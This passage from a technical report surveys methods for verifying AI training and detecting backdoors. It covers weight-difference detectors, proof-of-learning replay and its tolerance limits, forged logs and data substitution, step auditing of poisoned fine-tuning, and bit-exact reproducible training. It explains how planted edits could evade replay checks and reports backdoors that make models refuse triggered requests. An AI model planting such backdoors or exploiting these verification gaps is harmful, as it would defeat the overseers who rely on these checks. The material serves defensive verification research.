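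TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, also had trouble with larger models. Khilar quotes *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) as concluding that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

### Detection without the parent model

A verifier can sometimes find an edit without subtracting one set of weights from another. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied rank-one edits of single facts. They trained part of a language model to name the new answer from the edited matrix alone, and it was correct for 91 to 99 percent of edits in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. However, the 600 training examples were edits of the same model, so building such a detector requires a clean copy to edit.

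These edits are easy to read because they can dominate the matrix. In GPT2-XL, the largest rank-one piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a similarity of 0.98 out of 1). Removing the 11 largest pieces restored the original answer in about 94 percent of cases. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) reports that a moderate number of edits to the same matrix can also remain separable in its largest pieces.

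To distinguish edited matrices from clean ones, Youssef and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the largest pieces and counted how many different outputs the model produced. Edited versions of GPT-J averaged 2.46 different outputs, and clean versions averaged 1.37. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. A verifier cannot tell from these averages how often they would mistake a clean model for an edited one.

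*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compared detection with and without the parent model. The method takes the largest rank-one pieces of the difference between the model's weights and its parent's, and flags inputs that activate them unusually strongly while the model is running. It flagged 93 to 100 percent of inputs with a trigger. When the method was applied to the model's own weights instead, the results ranged from perfect detection to nearly random guessing.

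The table lists what each method needs and how often it raises false alarms. The rates are percentages of inputs for Zhong and Raghunathan, and of models, adapters or edits for the others.

| Method | Parent model | Other material needed | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar, after rescaling | Needed | About six clean fine-tuned models | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Adapter is already the difference | 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family | 50 of 50 in each family | 0 of 50 in each family |
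| Lelle, 1.5 billion weights | Adapter is already the difference | Clean adapters for the same model | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Lelle, 7 billion weights | Adapter is already the difference | Clean adapters for the same model | 9 of 19 | 0 of 4 |
| Zhong and Raghunathan | Needed | Ordinary inputs to the running model | 93–100% | Under 1% |
| Youssef and colleagues | Not needed for the suspect | 600 example edits of the same model | 91–99% named correctly | None given |

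Lelle used the 4 clean adapters to set the thresholds, so the absence of false alarms among them is not an independent test. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could be several percent.

No general result shows that every backdoor can evade such methods. Certain backdoors have been proven undetectable when the attacker directly controls the weights or the random numbers, but *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot get the same protection.

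In practice, someone who checks a model trained from scratch has no parent model to subtract from it, only a reproduction. None of these detectors was tested on the difference between two complete, independent training runs. Jia and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment with malicious servers by comparing only short stretches of training. The education start-up that pays for fine-tuning is better placed because it knows the parent model, but its model has 70 billion weights, ten times as many as the one on which Lelle's detector failed.

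## The view that checking single training steps is enough

A model trained from scratch has no parent model, but if the developer saved checkpoints, each one is the parent of the next. Supporters of step replay say the verifier can check each checkpoint against the one before it, so it doesn't need to compare two finished models.

The method relies on each training step depending only on the current state of the run, the batch and the settings. If the starting weights are genuine and every recorded step follows the recipe exactly, the final model must be the one the recipe produces. If the check allows a tolerance, however, the verifier knows only that each step is approximately right.

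### The proof-of-learning protocol

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning partly to settle disputes over who owns a model. Someone who trained the model would have a log of the training, while a thief who copied the finished weights would not. A company could also use the protocol to check training work that it had handed to outside computers. The trainer's log contains:

- the starting weights and the weights after every k steps
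- a list of the training examples in each batch
- a hash of those examples, so that the trainer cannot swap them later
- the settings for each step, such as the learning rate.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it. If the training started from an existing model, the trainer must also supply a log for that model. The verifier then follows these steps:

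1. Test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the declared distribution.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints, and pick the Q largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. Check the hashes of the examples used in those moves.
4. Redo the k steps of each chosen move from the checkpoint before it, with the recorded examples and settings.
5. Reject the log if any result lies farther than the tolerance δ from the recorded weights.

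In the first test, at least one layer of ResNet-20 stopped looking random after an average of seven training steps, and a single step was enough for ResNet-50. A trainer would therefore find it hard to pass off trained weights as a fresh random initialization.

The verifier picks the largest steps because honest training steps tend to be small, but a log that joins two unrelated runs contains a jump about as large as the reference distance. Replaying only the largest step in each pass would expose this jump in the ResNet experiments. A verifier who replayed the same number of steps at random would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

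The protocol also covers edits made after training, because the released weights must match the last entry in the log. If the developer leaves an edit out of the log, the released weights will not match that entry. If the developer records the edit as part of a training step, replaying that step will not reproduce it.

### Where the tolerance must lie

The tolerance must be larger than the error of honest replays and far smaller than the reference distance, because a tolerance as large as the reference distance could let even an unrelated model pass. In the ResNet experiments, these two limits were far apart for single steps.

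The lower limit on the tolerance rises with the number of replays. Suppose the verifier replays the five largest moves in each of 200 passes through the data, or 1,000 in all. If an honest replay passes 99.9 percent of the time and the replays are independent, an honest log passes all 1,000 only 37 percent of the time. For the log to pass 99 percent of the time, each replay must pass 99.999 percent of the time. The tolerance must allow for very rare honest errors as well as typical ones.

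Jia and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide, setting δ to the average size of a few training updates. An undeclared change as large as an ordinary update could then pass. That may not matter much in an ownership dispute, but it does when the verifier is looking for a backdoor.

### What the tolerance allows over a whole run

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, trained the same two image classifiers and measured the norm of the finished weights. For ResNet-20 it was 55.5 units. The reference distance of 71.4 units is therefore 1.29 norms, which agrees with the earlier estimate from the angle between independent models. The honest error of a single step is then

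0.001 × 1.29 ≈ 0.0013 norms

An edit of 1 percent of the norm, made in one step, is nearly eight times as large as the honest error, so a verifier who replays that step with a tolerance of, say, twice the honest error will easily catch it. In the earlier endpoint comparison, the same edit changed the distance by only about 0.003 percent.

The result is very different if the deviation is spread over many steps. Even if the tolerance is no larger than the honest error, the deviations it permits over the whole run add up to

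78,000 × 0.0013 ≈ 100 norms

Two unrelated models are only 1.29 norms apart, so the slack allowed over about 1,000 steps, little more than 1 percent of the run, would be enough to move from one to the other. Every step in a log could therefore pass while the run ended at weights that the declared recipe would never have produced.

The figure of 100 norms is a worst case, in which every deviation points the same way and later training neither shrinks nor amplifies it. Rounding errors in honest training should be closer to random. If 78,000 errors pointed in unrelated directions, their total would be about √78,000 × 0.0013, or 0.36 norms. The full reruns of ResNet-20 ended about 1.23 norms from the originals, probably because training amplified the early errors. However, the single-step figure is too rough for a close comparison.

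A verifier could test for consistent deviations by replaying many steps in a row, adding up the errors as vectors, and checking whether the sum grows faster than it would if the errors were random. Proof-of-learning compares only the length of each error with δ. The extra test could raise false alarms, because two types of chip may round differently in a consistent way. It would also require the verifier to replay a long stretch of the run.

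The tolerance can be much smaller when single steps are more repeatable. The weights of the three identically configured language-model runs described earlier differed by only 2.5 millionths of their norm after one step, about 500 times less than the ResNet-20 figure. With that tolerance, a trainer would need at least 4,000 steps to accumulate an edit of 1 percent. But the learning rate is usually low at the start of training, so later steps may be noisier.

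### Why nobody can calculate the best tolerance

A verifier would ideally use the tightest tolerance that honest trainers can meet. Fang and colleagues proved that such a tolerance exists for each step, under mild assumptions about the noise. If many honest trainers repeat one step from the same checkpoint, their results scatter around an average. The share of results within a given distance of that average rises smoothly from 0 to 100 percent as the distance grows from zero. For any acceptance rate the verifier requires, there is therefore a smallest distance that achieves it.

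A matching theorem covers misses, where the verifier accepts a forged update. If dishonest updates follow a known distribution, there is a largest radius that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. The verifier's tolerance must be no larger than this radius and no smaller than the radius needed to accept honest trainers. If the radius needed for honest trainers is the larger of the two, no tolerance meets both requirements.

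The proofs do not show how to calculate either radius. To do that, the verifier would need to know how rounding errors are distributed at each step, which depends on the weights, the settings, the chip and the software. Nobody has a precise enough model of this noise. Jia and colleagues assumed that the errors follow the same distribution throughout training, which would justify one fixed tolerance for the whole run. Fang and colleagues found that fixed tolerances can be much too loose.

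In their own experiments, they set the tolerance by hand at 0.008 of the reference distance. For ResNet-20 this is about 0.0103 norms, eight times the honest error of a single step, so the 1 percent edit would barely fit inside it. A verifier gets the large margin in the earlier calculation only by measuring the honest error and keeping the tolerance close to it.

### Forged logs and proposed repairs

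Forged logs and logs with substituted training data have passed such checks, in some cases even when the verifier replayed every step. The designers of proof-of-learning disputed the first published attack but accepted that the protocol had weaknesses. Replying in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues pointed out that the attackers had chosen the checkpoint interval, which the verifier should set. Shortening the interval from 100 steps to 10 made the attack fail on the 100-class image task.

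In their reply, Fang and colleagues also questioned the attackers' measurements. The errors the attackers reported for honest reproduction were about a tenth of those Jia and colleagues had found between two machines, which suggested that the attackers had trained and verified on the same machine. If so, the attack depended on an unusually favourable setting. Fang and colleagues nevertheless conceded that forgers can exploit a fixed tolerance, and in their 2022 paper they presented attacks that needed less computation and did not depend on the checkpoint interval.

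Long intervals between checkpoints make planted edits harder to detect, even without a forged log. The disputed attack used a tolerance of 0.1 times the reference distance. For ResNet-50, this is about 13 percent of the norm, as large as the largest backdoor edit that Garg and colleagues made in their image classifiers. A developer could make an edit of that size between two checkpoints and still pass the check.

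Some proposed repairs concern the log. The trainer should commit to the data by publishing hashes of it before the verifier chooses which steps to replay, and should timestamp the log. The data can stay private until the verifier asks for it, which makes it harder for someone else to construct a false log for the same model.

Another repair is to let the tolerance vary from step to step:

δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

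Here g is the recorded change in the weights, g′ is the change the verifier gets by replaying the step, and α is a number the verifier chooses. This rule limits how much g and g′ can differ in direction as well as in size. With α = 1, the difference between g and g′ must be shorter than both of them, so the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. With α = 0.1, the angle is less than about 6 degrees.

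Fang and colleagues tested the rule with α = 1, and it rejected the known forgeries that had exploited the fixed tolerance. Because the tolerance shrinks with the updates, they also checked whether it became too strict for honest trainers. Five honest runs with a learning rate 100 times lower than usual all passed.

The rule gives less protection against planted edits. With α = 1, a trainer can still add an undeclared change nearly as large as the honest update. A smaller α would leave less room, but α must stay above the honest error, which again has to be measured. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove the protocol robust without a better understanding of how neural networks train. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proof-of-learning that can withstand deliberate attacks as an open problem.

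Substituted data should be easier to catch. A trainer who used forbidden examples might claim to have used permitted ones, but the permitted examples would have to produce almost the same change in the weights. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested how closely existing forging methods can match that change. They trained four small networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, then recomputed each run ten times on the same and on different hardware to measure the error that arises without forgery.

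Training on the substituted data produced weights that differed from the recorded ones by much more than the rounding noise of honest replays, often by several orders of magnitude more. Earlier attacks had looked successful because nobody had compared their errors with this noise. A verifier who measures the noise first can set a tolerance that catches these attacks. Better methods of substitution may still appear. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding valid examples with exactly the same effect is computationally infeasible even for very simple models, but they have not proved it.

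### Checking which data the trainer used

The security argument for proof-of-learning is that forging a log should take at least as much computation as training the model. This deters a thief, but not a developer who plants a backdoor in a model they train, because they have already done that computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, that the verifier should detect a false account of the training data even if the trainer can use more computation than the original run required.

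Their replay test measures the error relative to how far the weights moved:

relative error = ‖Ŵ_i − W_i‖ / [½ (‖Ŵ_i − W_{i−1}‖ + ‖W_i − W_{i−1}‖)]

W_{i−1} and W_i are two successive recorded checkpoints, and Ŵ_i is the verifier's reproduction of the second. A relative error of 0.05 means W_i and Ŵ_i differ by 5 percent of the average distance moved. As with the rule above, the permitted error shrinks when the weights move less.

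Replaying the whole run would be too expensive, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test for every segment, the stretch of training between two checkpoints. It relies on the tendency of models to remember their most recent training examples for a short time. For an example d and weights W, the score is

memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

If the trainer reported the data honestly, the examples from a training segment should score highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 with 124 million weights and in Pythia models with up to one billion. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

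The verifier can run this test on only 1 percent of the examples. Each sampled example needs about four loss calculations, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as a training computation. The test therefore takes 4 × ⅓ × 1 percent, or about 1.3 percent, of the compute used for training. Any replays take additional compute.

The test works well for data that the trainer declared but skipped, but it cannot reveal data that the trainer used without declaring, because the verifier does not have those examples to score. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 18 segments of 1,000 steps and added undeclared data to one of them, either 50 percent more text from the same source or 5 percent more data consisting of code. Memorization scores for the declared data looked normal, but the weights moved unusually far in the affected segment, and replaying it exposed the addition.

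Even the smaller addition was about 0.3 percent of the data for the whole run, more than 1,000 times the share of poisoned text that planted a backdoor in the largest model Souly and colleagues tested. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect backdoors inserted through small additions of data, or small direct changes to the weights.

The method also requires the trainer to derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset, so that changing one example changes both the starting weights and the data order. This makes it hard to prepare a second dataset that fits the same log. Deriving the seed this way does not work for reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist before the run begins.

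### Checking for backdoors after each step

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, specifically for detecting backdoors in language models. An auditor checks training steps while the run is still in progress. The trainer performs one step and reports the batch, the settings and the new weights. The auditor repeats the step from the same earlier checkpoint, but updates only the last layers of the network. If the distance between the auditor's and trainer's versions of those layers exceeds a threshold, the auditor rejects the step.

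This shortcut works because the backward pass runs from the output toward the input, so the auditor can stop once it has covered the last layers. In a single step, these layers should get the same update as in full training, apart from rounding. Over several steps the updates differ, because the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay fixed. Detection became worse when Seddik and colleagues let the auditor replay more than one step at a time.

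The auditor sets the threshold by repeating honest training several times and taking a quantile of the resulting distances, a value that a chosen share of them fall below. This bases the threshold on measured variation rather than a theory of rounding noise.

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and replaced between 10 and 75 percent of the examples in a batch with poisoned ones. One type of backdoor made the model refuse ordinary requests that contained a trigger. The table shows how often this backdoor succeeded and the smallest share of poisoned examples that raised the distance in the output layer clearly above its honest level.

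| Model | Success with 10% poisoned (%) | Success with 25% poisoned (%) | Poisoned share at which the distance clearly rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.4 | 88.1 | 50% |
| Falcon-3-1B | 42.7 | 69.8 | About 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 24.5 | 84.1 | About 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 15.7 | 69.3 | About 10% |

Checking only the output layer was least sensitive for Llama, the model in which the backdoor worked best. Replaying a few more layers improved detection, and for Llama it revealed smaller shares of poisoned data. The auditor can therefore increase sensitivity by repeating more of the computation.

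The check also detected undeclared steps. When the trainer reported one step but performed three more on poisoned batches, the distance was more than three times as large as for a single poisoned step. Undeclared steps affected the distance more than the share of poisoned examples did.

Seddik and colleagues report how much the distance grew, but not how many poisoned steps the auditor caught or how many honest steps failed. The quantile used as the threshold does set the expected rate of false alarms. If 99 percent of honest distances fall below the threshold, about one honest step in 100 will fail, or about ten in a run of 1,000 steps.

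The tests also used far more poison than an attacker may need. With 25 percent of the batch poisoned, the models refused 14.5 to 46.4 percent of requests without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have revealed the problem. A few hundred poisoned documents scattered through pre-training would make up a much smaller share of each batch. Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so we don't know whether the effect of those documents on one step would exceed the rounding noise.

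In the best case, checking a step took a third as long as training it, so checking every step would take at least a third as long as the training run. The method requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer. It is also poorly suited to LoRA, which usually leaves the output layer unchanged.

An auditor who replays only the last few layers saves time but would miss any edit confined to earlier layers, however large. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek placed most of its direct edits in the final layer, where this check should find them. If the check missed an edit, the next replay would start from the edited checkpoint, and the edit would become part of the accepted record. To rule this out, the auditor must compare every layer, which means repeating the whole training step.

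## The view that the variation must be removed altogether

Step replay with a tolerance allows a small deviation at every step, and over a long run these deviations can add up to an entirely different model. Supporters of exact reproduction therefore want developers to remove the rounding differences instead of measuring them. The tolerance is then zero, so a single wrong bit fails the check.

An exact check needs no estimate of how much honest runs vary. The two sides can compare short hashes instead of gigabytes of weights, and small deviations cannot build up from one step to the next. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that approximate checks such as proof-of-learning may suit only low-value work, because researchers have shown practical attacks on them.

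Removing the variation altogether is difficult because developers have to find every source of it. Removing most sources may achieve little, since training can amplify a one-bit difference.

### Where the bits differ and how to make them match

The order of additions is the largest source of the variation. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that this order can be fixed without adding all the numbers one at a time. Adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven additions, each of which has to wait for the one before. Adding them in pairs, and then adding the sums in pairs until one number is left, is an equally fixed order. It also takes seven additions, but only three rounds, because the additions within each round can run in parallel.

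Software usually picks the order of additions that runs fastest on a given chip. It may time hundreds of versions of the same kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) and keep the fastest, even though the versions give different bits. NVIDIA does not fully disclose the order used by cuBLAS, its standard library for multiplying matrices. The matrix units in modern GPUs also add several products at once and round only the total, so the result also depends on how many products are added before each rounding.

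Integers avoid the problem because adding them is exact as long as the total fits. Donaghy and colleagues did most of Open-1B's matrix multiplications with 8-bit integers and kept the totals in 32-bit integers, which made the sums exact as well as faster to compute.

Gensyn's library, RepOps, removes several smaller sources of variation by imposing one convention on all hardware. Some chips round a × b + c once and others round it twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. In the common 32-bit format, nonzero numbers within about 10⁻³⁸ of zero have fewer significant digits and are slow to compute with. Ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep these numbers by default, while Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere, because it can only do what the least capable chip can.

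Random numbers can differ even when the seed is the same. Srivastava and colleagues compared five types of NVIDIA GPU and got identical random numbers when they requested at most 40,960 at a time. At 40,961, one of the older types gave different numbers, and at 69,633 a second type did too. They solved this by requesting the numbers in smaller blocks. RepOps instead calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the way a chip divides the work doesn't affect the numbers.

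The training examples must also arrive in the same order. Ordinary data loaders change the order when the number of GPUs changes, which would make it impossible to replay a cluster's work on one computer. Open-1B's developers first defined a single sequence of text windows and then divided it among the GPUs. With R GPUs, GPU r takes window m whenever m divided by R leaves a remainder of r. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU reads a window but not which windows each step contains.

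The last source of variation is communication between GPUs. Each GPU computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and the cluster adds these gradients in an order that NVIDIA's communication software sets to suit the cluster. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same gradients on a single device, the result matched the cluster's to about one part in 10¹¹, but not bit for bit. They replaced this step with one that adds gradients in a fixed order. They also had to standardize the averaging, because a CPU divides by the number of GPUs while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by the reciprocal, and the last bit can differ.

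### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to match the results of two GPUs that add numbers in different orders. Both GPUs compute with 64-bit numbers, which carry more digits than the model needs, and round the output of every layer to 32 bits. The differences between the GPUs affect only the last digits of the 64-bit result, so rounding usually erases them.

Rounding fails when a value lies almost halfway between two neighbouring 32-bit numbers. To take a simpler case, when rounding to whole numbers, a trainer that gets 3.5000001 rounds to 4, while an auditor that gets 3.4999999 rounds to 3. The trainer therefore records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

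Copying the trainer's rounding direction would cause errors near a permitted result. If the trainer gets 3.9999999 and rounds up to 4, an auditor who gets 4.0000001 and also rounds up will reach 5. When a value is this close to a permitted result, the trainer records "ignore" and the auditor rounds to the nearest permitted result. Each log entry has three possible values (up, down or ignore), so five entries fit in one byte, which can hold 256 values and needs only 3⁵ = 243.

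Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. They trained ResNet-50 from random weights for 100 passes through 50,000 images, and fine-tuned GPT-2 for one pass through a collection of Shakespeare's writing. In every pairing, the auditor's weights matched the trainer's exactly. When the auditor rounded without copying the recorded directions, the weights still diverged. The table shows the resources needed for one training step.

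| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 23 million | 117 million |
| Log with one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Rounding directions the auditor had to correct | About 25 | About 21 |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's 1.3 to 1.7 times. Storage is the greater obstacle. The ResNet-50 log for one step is about as large as the network's weights, and would reach about 7.5 terabytes over the run's roughly 78,000 steps. The GPT-2 steps contained only 512 tokens each, so the log needed about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the 400 billion tokens used to train Open-1B would require about 16 petabytes, and Open-1B is a much larger network than GPT-2. The auditor needs only 20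 to 25 of the many millions of entries in each step, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees the differences between GPUs will always stay within the extra digits, and that the method requires higher precision than the finished model needs, whereas developers now commonly train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Srivastava and colleagues leave training on many machines to future work.

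The log also leaves the trainer a little freedom. If n values fall almost halfway between two permitted results, a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU can choose among 2ⁿ combinations of rounding directions, and the auditor will copy whichever combination is in the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer cannot use this freedom to insert a backdoor of its choice, because every option still uses the declared data and settings. An auditor could also notice an unusually large number of corrections. They still say the risk needs more study, since a trainer could produce many models this way and keep the one it likes best.

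### Fixing the order and narrowing the dispute

Arun and colleagues chose to make all hardware compute in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. RepOps lets the GPU compute these numbers in parallel, but adds the products for each number one after another in a fixed order. This removes the need for a log of rounding directions, which the trainer could manipulate.

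Verde, the protocol built on this library, is for a client who pays several outside companies to run the same training job. If their final hashes agree, the client accepts the result. If two of them disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the training:

1. Both trainers send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee finds the first checkpoint on which they disagree.
2. They rerun the stretch just before it with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat this until a single training step remains.
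3. They send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation that differs.
4. If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the declared model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to its source. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the trainers must rerun less than 6 percent of the training. With 100, the figure falls to about 1.1 percent, but storing the checkpoints takes a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights.

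The guarantee holds only if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them submit the same tampered model, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The client must also pay for the training at least twice, and for the slower arithmetic. In 2025, reproducible training of a one-billion-weight Llama model took 67 percent longer than ordinary training on an A100 GPU and 374 percent longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight Llama with LoRA took 126 percent longer. These tests used 32-bit numbers, and the library could not yet coordinate several GPUs.

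### Open-1B

Open-1B extended the approach to a complete training run on a cluster. Donaghy and colleagues trained its 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific writing, using six machines with eight H100 GPUs each. The run had 80,957 steps and took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of active training. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each new segment started from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, so the developers could confirm that those steps gave the same hashes both times.

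To measure the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues built the same model in ordinary PyTorch and compared the speeds. The table gives speeds in thousands of tokens per second, followed by how many times slower the reproducible versions were.

| Machines | PyTorch, 16-bit | Reproducible, 16-bit | Reproducible, 8-bit | Slowdown, 16-bit | Slowdown, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
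| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 10.1 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 8.8 | 5.2 |

They used the 8-bit version for the released model. It was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than the PyTorch version, but this understates the slowdown from reproducibility alone, because 8-bit arithmetic is faster than the PyTorch version's 16-bit arithmetic. When both versions used 16-bit numbers, the reproducible one was 8.8 to 12.2 times slower. The gap narrowed on more machines mainly because the slow network between them slowed PyTorch. On a faster network, the slowdown would probably stay closer to the one-machine figure.

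These speeds also exclude hashing. At every step, the cluster computed a hash of its data, weights, gradients and optimizer state, which took about 6 seconds. That was 21 percent of the step time on six machines and would add up to more than five days over the run. With hashing, the cluster processed about 169,000 tokens per second, while PyTorch processed 6.7 times as many. At PyTorch's speed, the training would have taken about four days. Donaghy and colleagues expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs instead of first copying the data to the main processor.

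Fixed-order communication added less time overall, but its share grew as the cluster got larger. Adding up gradients took 1.13 times as long as with NVIDIA's software across two machines, and 3.54 times as long across six. The method combines machines in pairs, so it works best when their number is a power of two.

The released model also predicts text less well than a 16-bit model would. After 400 billion tokens, its loss was about 0.2 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms) higher than that of the PyTorch version trained on the same data in the same order, which makes its perplexity about 22 percent higher. This gap comes mostly from the 8-bit numbers, not from fixing the order of additions, but the developers chose 8 bits to offset the slowdown that the fixed order causes.

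### Replaying one step on one computer

In the main phase of training, the 48 GPUs divided each batch into 288 small portions. An auditor with one computer works through all of them in turn:

1. Restore the weights and optimizer state from before the step, and reconstruct the batch from the seed and the position in the data.
2. Take the portions that belonged to the first GPU, compute the gradient on each and add the gradients in order.
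3. Do the same for the other seven GPUs in that machine, adding each result to a running total, and then take the average.
4. Repeat this for the other five machines, combining the six results in the same order as the cluster did.
5. Apply the optimizer's update and compare the hash of the new state with the published one.

For six machines, the order in the fourth stage is ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). The auditor's program adds two results as soon as both are ready, so it never has to store all six. With eight machines it would store at most four results at once, and it can move idle ones to disk. An ordinary computer can therefore repeat the cluster's work, but much more slowly.

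### Is a large slowdown unavoidable?

Open-1B's slowdown comes partly from its fixed order and partly from software that its developers have not fully optimized. Donaghy and colleagues report that their cluster used only about 5 percent of its theoretical computing power. Yang and colleagues got much closer to ordinary speed with a known, fixed order, though they tested only individual operations. They made a widely used GPU compiler add numbers in balanced pairs, and 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10 percent of the speed of versions with a free order. On the H100, five of ten ran faster. They also worked out the order in which cuBLAS adds and wrote kernels that matched it bit for bit on three recent NVIDIA GPUs, except in cases affected by a bug they found in cuBLAS.

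Complete training runs can also be deterministic with little slowdown when the hardware stays the same. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Deterministic settings made each step 1.6 percent slower with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent with 4,096 and 8.2 percent with 8,192. Most of the extra time went into the backward pass for attention. *DASH* (2026) presents a faster deterministic schedule for that operation. It reports that gradients differed by about 10⁻⁴ between identical backward passes with ordinary kernels, while deterministic kernels gave the same bits every time.

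Variation is harder to remove when single layers are split across several GPUs, as developers of very large models often do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the fast method of adding results within a machine was not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes, and that the deterministic alternatives reduced communication speed by 64 to 89 percent. The researchers expect a purpose-built routine to solve this, but have not demonstrated one yet. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) offers a related solution for running a finished model, which adds results in a tree-shaped order that does not depend on how many GPUs share a layer.

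The best evidence from a frontier developer is *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes deterministic kernels for the entire training process and reports minimal performance overhead. In ordinary attention kernels, many processing units add their gradients to one shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek gives each unit its own total, then adds the totals in a fixed order. The model also sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and when several GPUs write results to the same block of memory, the position of each result can depend on which arrives first. DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens in advance and gives the GPUs separate blocks.

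DeepSeek wanted to make faults easier to find and to keep the stages of training consistent. It sought identical results across repeated runs, not across different types of chip. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) goes further and calls bit-exact reproduction of large models a "tractable engineering problem", but it bases this largely on experiments with running models, which is simpler than training them.

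How much a zero tolerance slows training therefore depends on who does the checking. An auditor who can rent the same GPUs and use the same software needs only deterministic training, which slowed the 7-billion-weight Llama by less than 10 percent. Anyone who wants to check with different hardware needs training that is bitwise reproducible across hardware, and the only full training run of that kind among these examples was several times slower than normal. Open-1B's developers had to accept the larger slowdown because they wanted people to be able to check their work on home computers.

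### What an exact match leaves open

Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary. An auditor who uses it can confirm that the published training code, run with the library, produces the published weights, but also has to trust that the library works as described. A fault in the library would affect the training and the replay in the same way, so the hashes would still match.

Bit-for-bit replay can miss a fault in the training code. This is a realistic concern, because Open-1B's developers found such a fault during an earlier attempt at training. Their 8-bit attention code returned a gradient of zero for one group of weights, and the model compensated in a way that made the other gradients grow slowly. The developers noticed the growth after about 116 billion tokens and corrected the code. A replay with the same code would have reproduced the zeros exactly. A second implementation,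 written independently to the same rules for order and rounding, would be a stronger check.

Hardware faults create the opposite problem, a mismatch without tampering. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite evidence from large data centres that a GPU silently produces a wrong result about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of use. Open-1B's training took about 32,000 GPU-hours, so the expected number of such errors is between 0.3 and 3. For a run of 10 million GPU-hours, it is 100 to 1,000.

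An exact check would flag every error that changed the recorded state, and nobody can tell from a single changed bit whether a fault or a person caused it. A verifier of a very large run would have to decide how many unexplained mismatches to accept, which is itself a tolerance. Such a limit is still much stricter than a tolerance at every step, because each mismatch is confined to a known step and the verifier can examine how it changed the weights. A developer could also catch faults by computing every step twice before publishing it, though this would double the computation.

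### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof would let a verifier check training without repeating it. The trainer produces a short proof that the computation was correct, and anyone can check it quickly. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can also keep the weights and data secret, so a verifier could check models whose developers refuse to release either.

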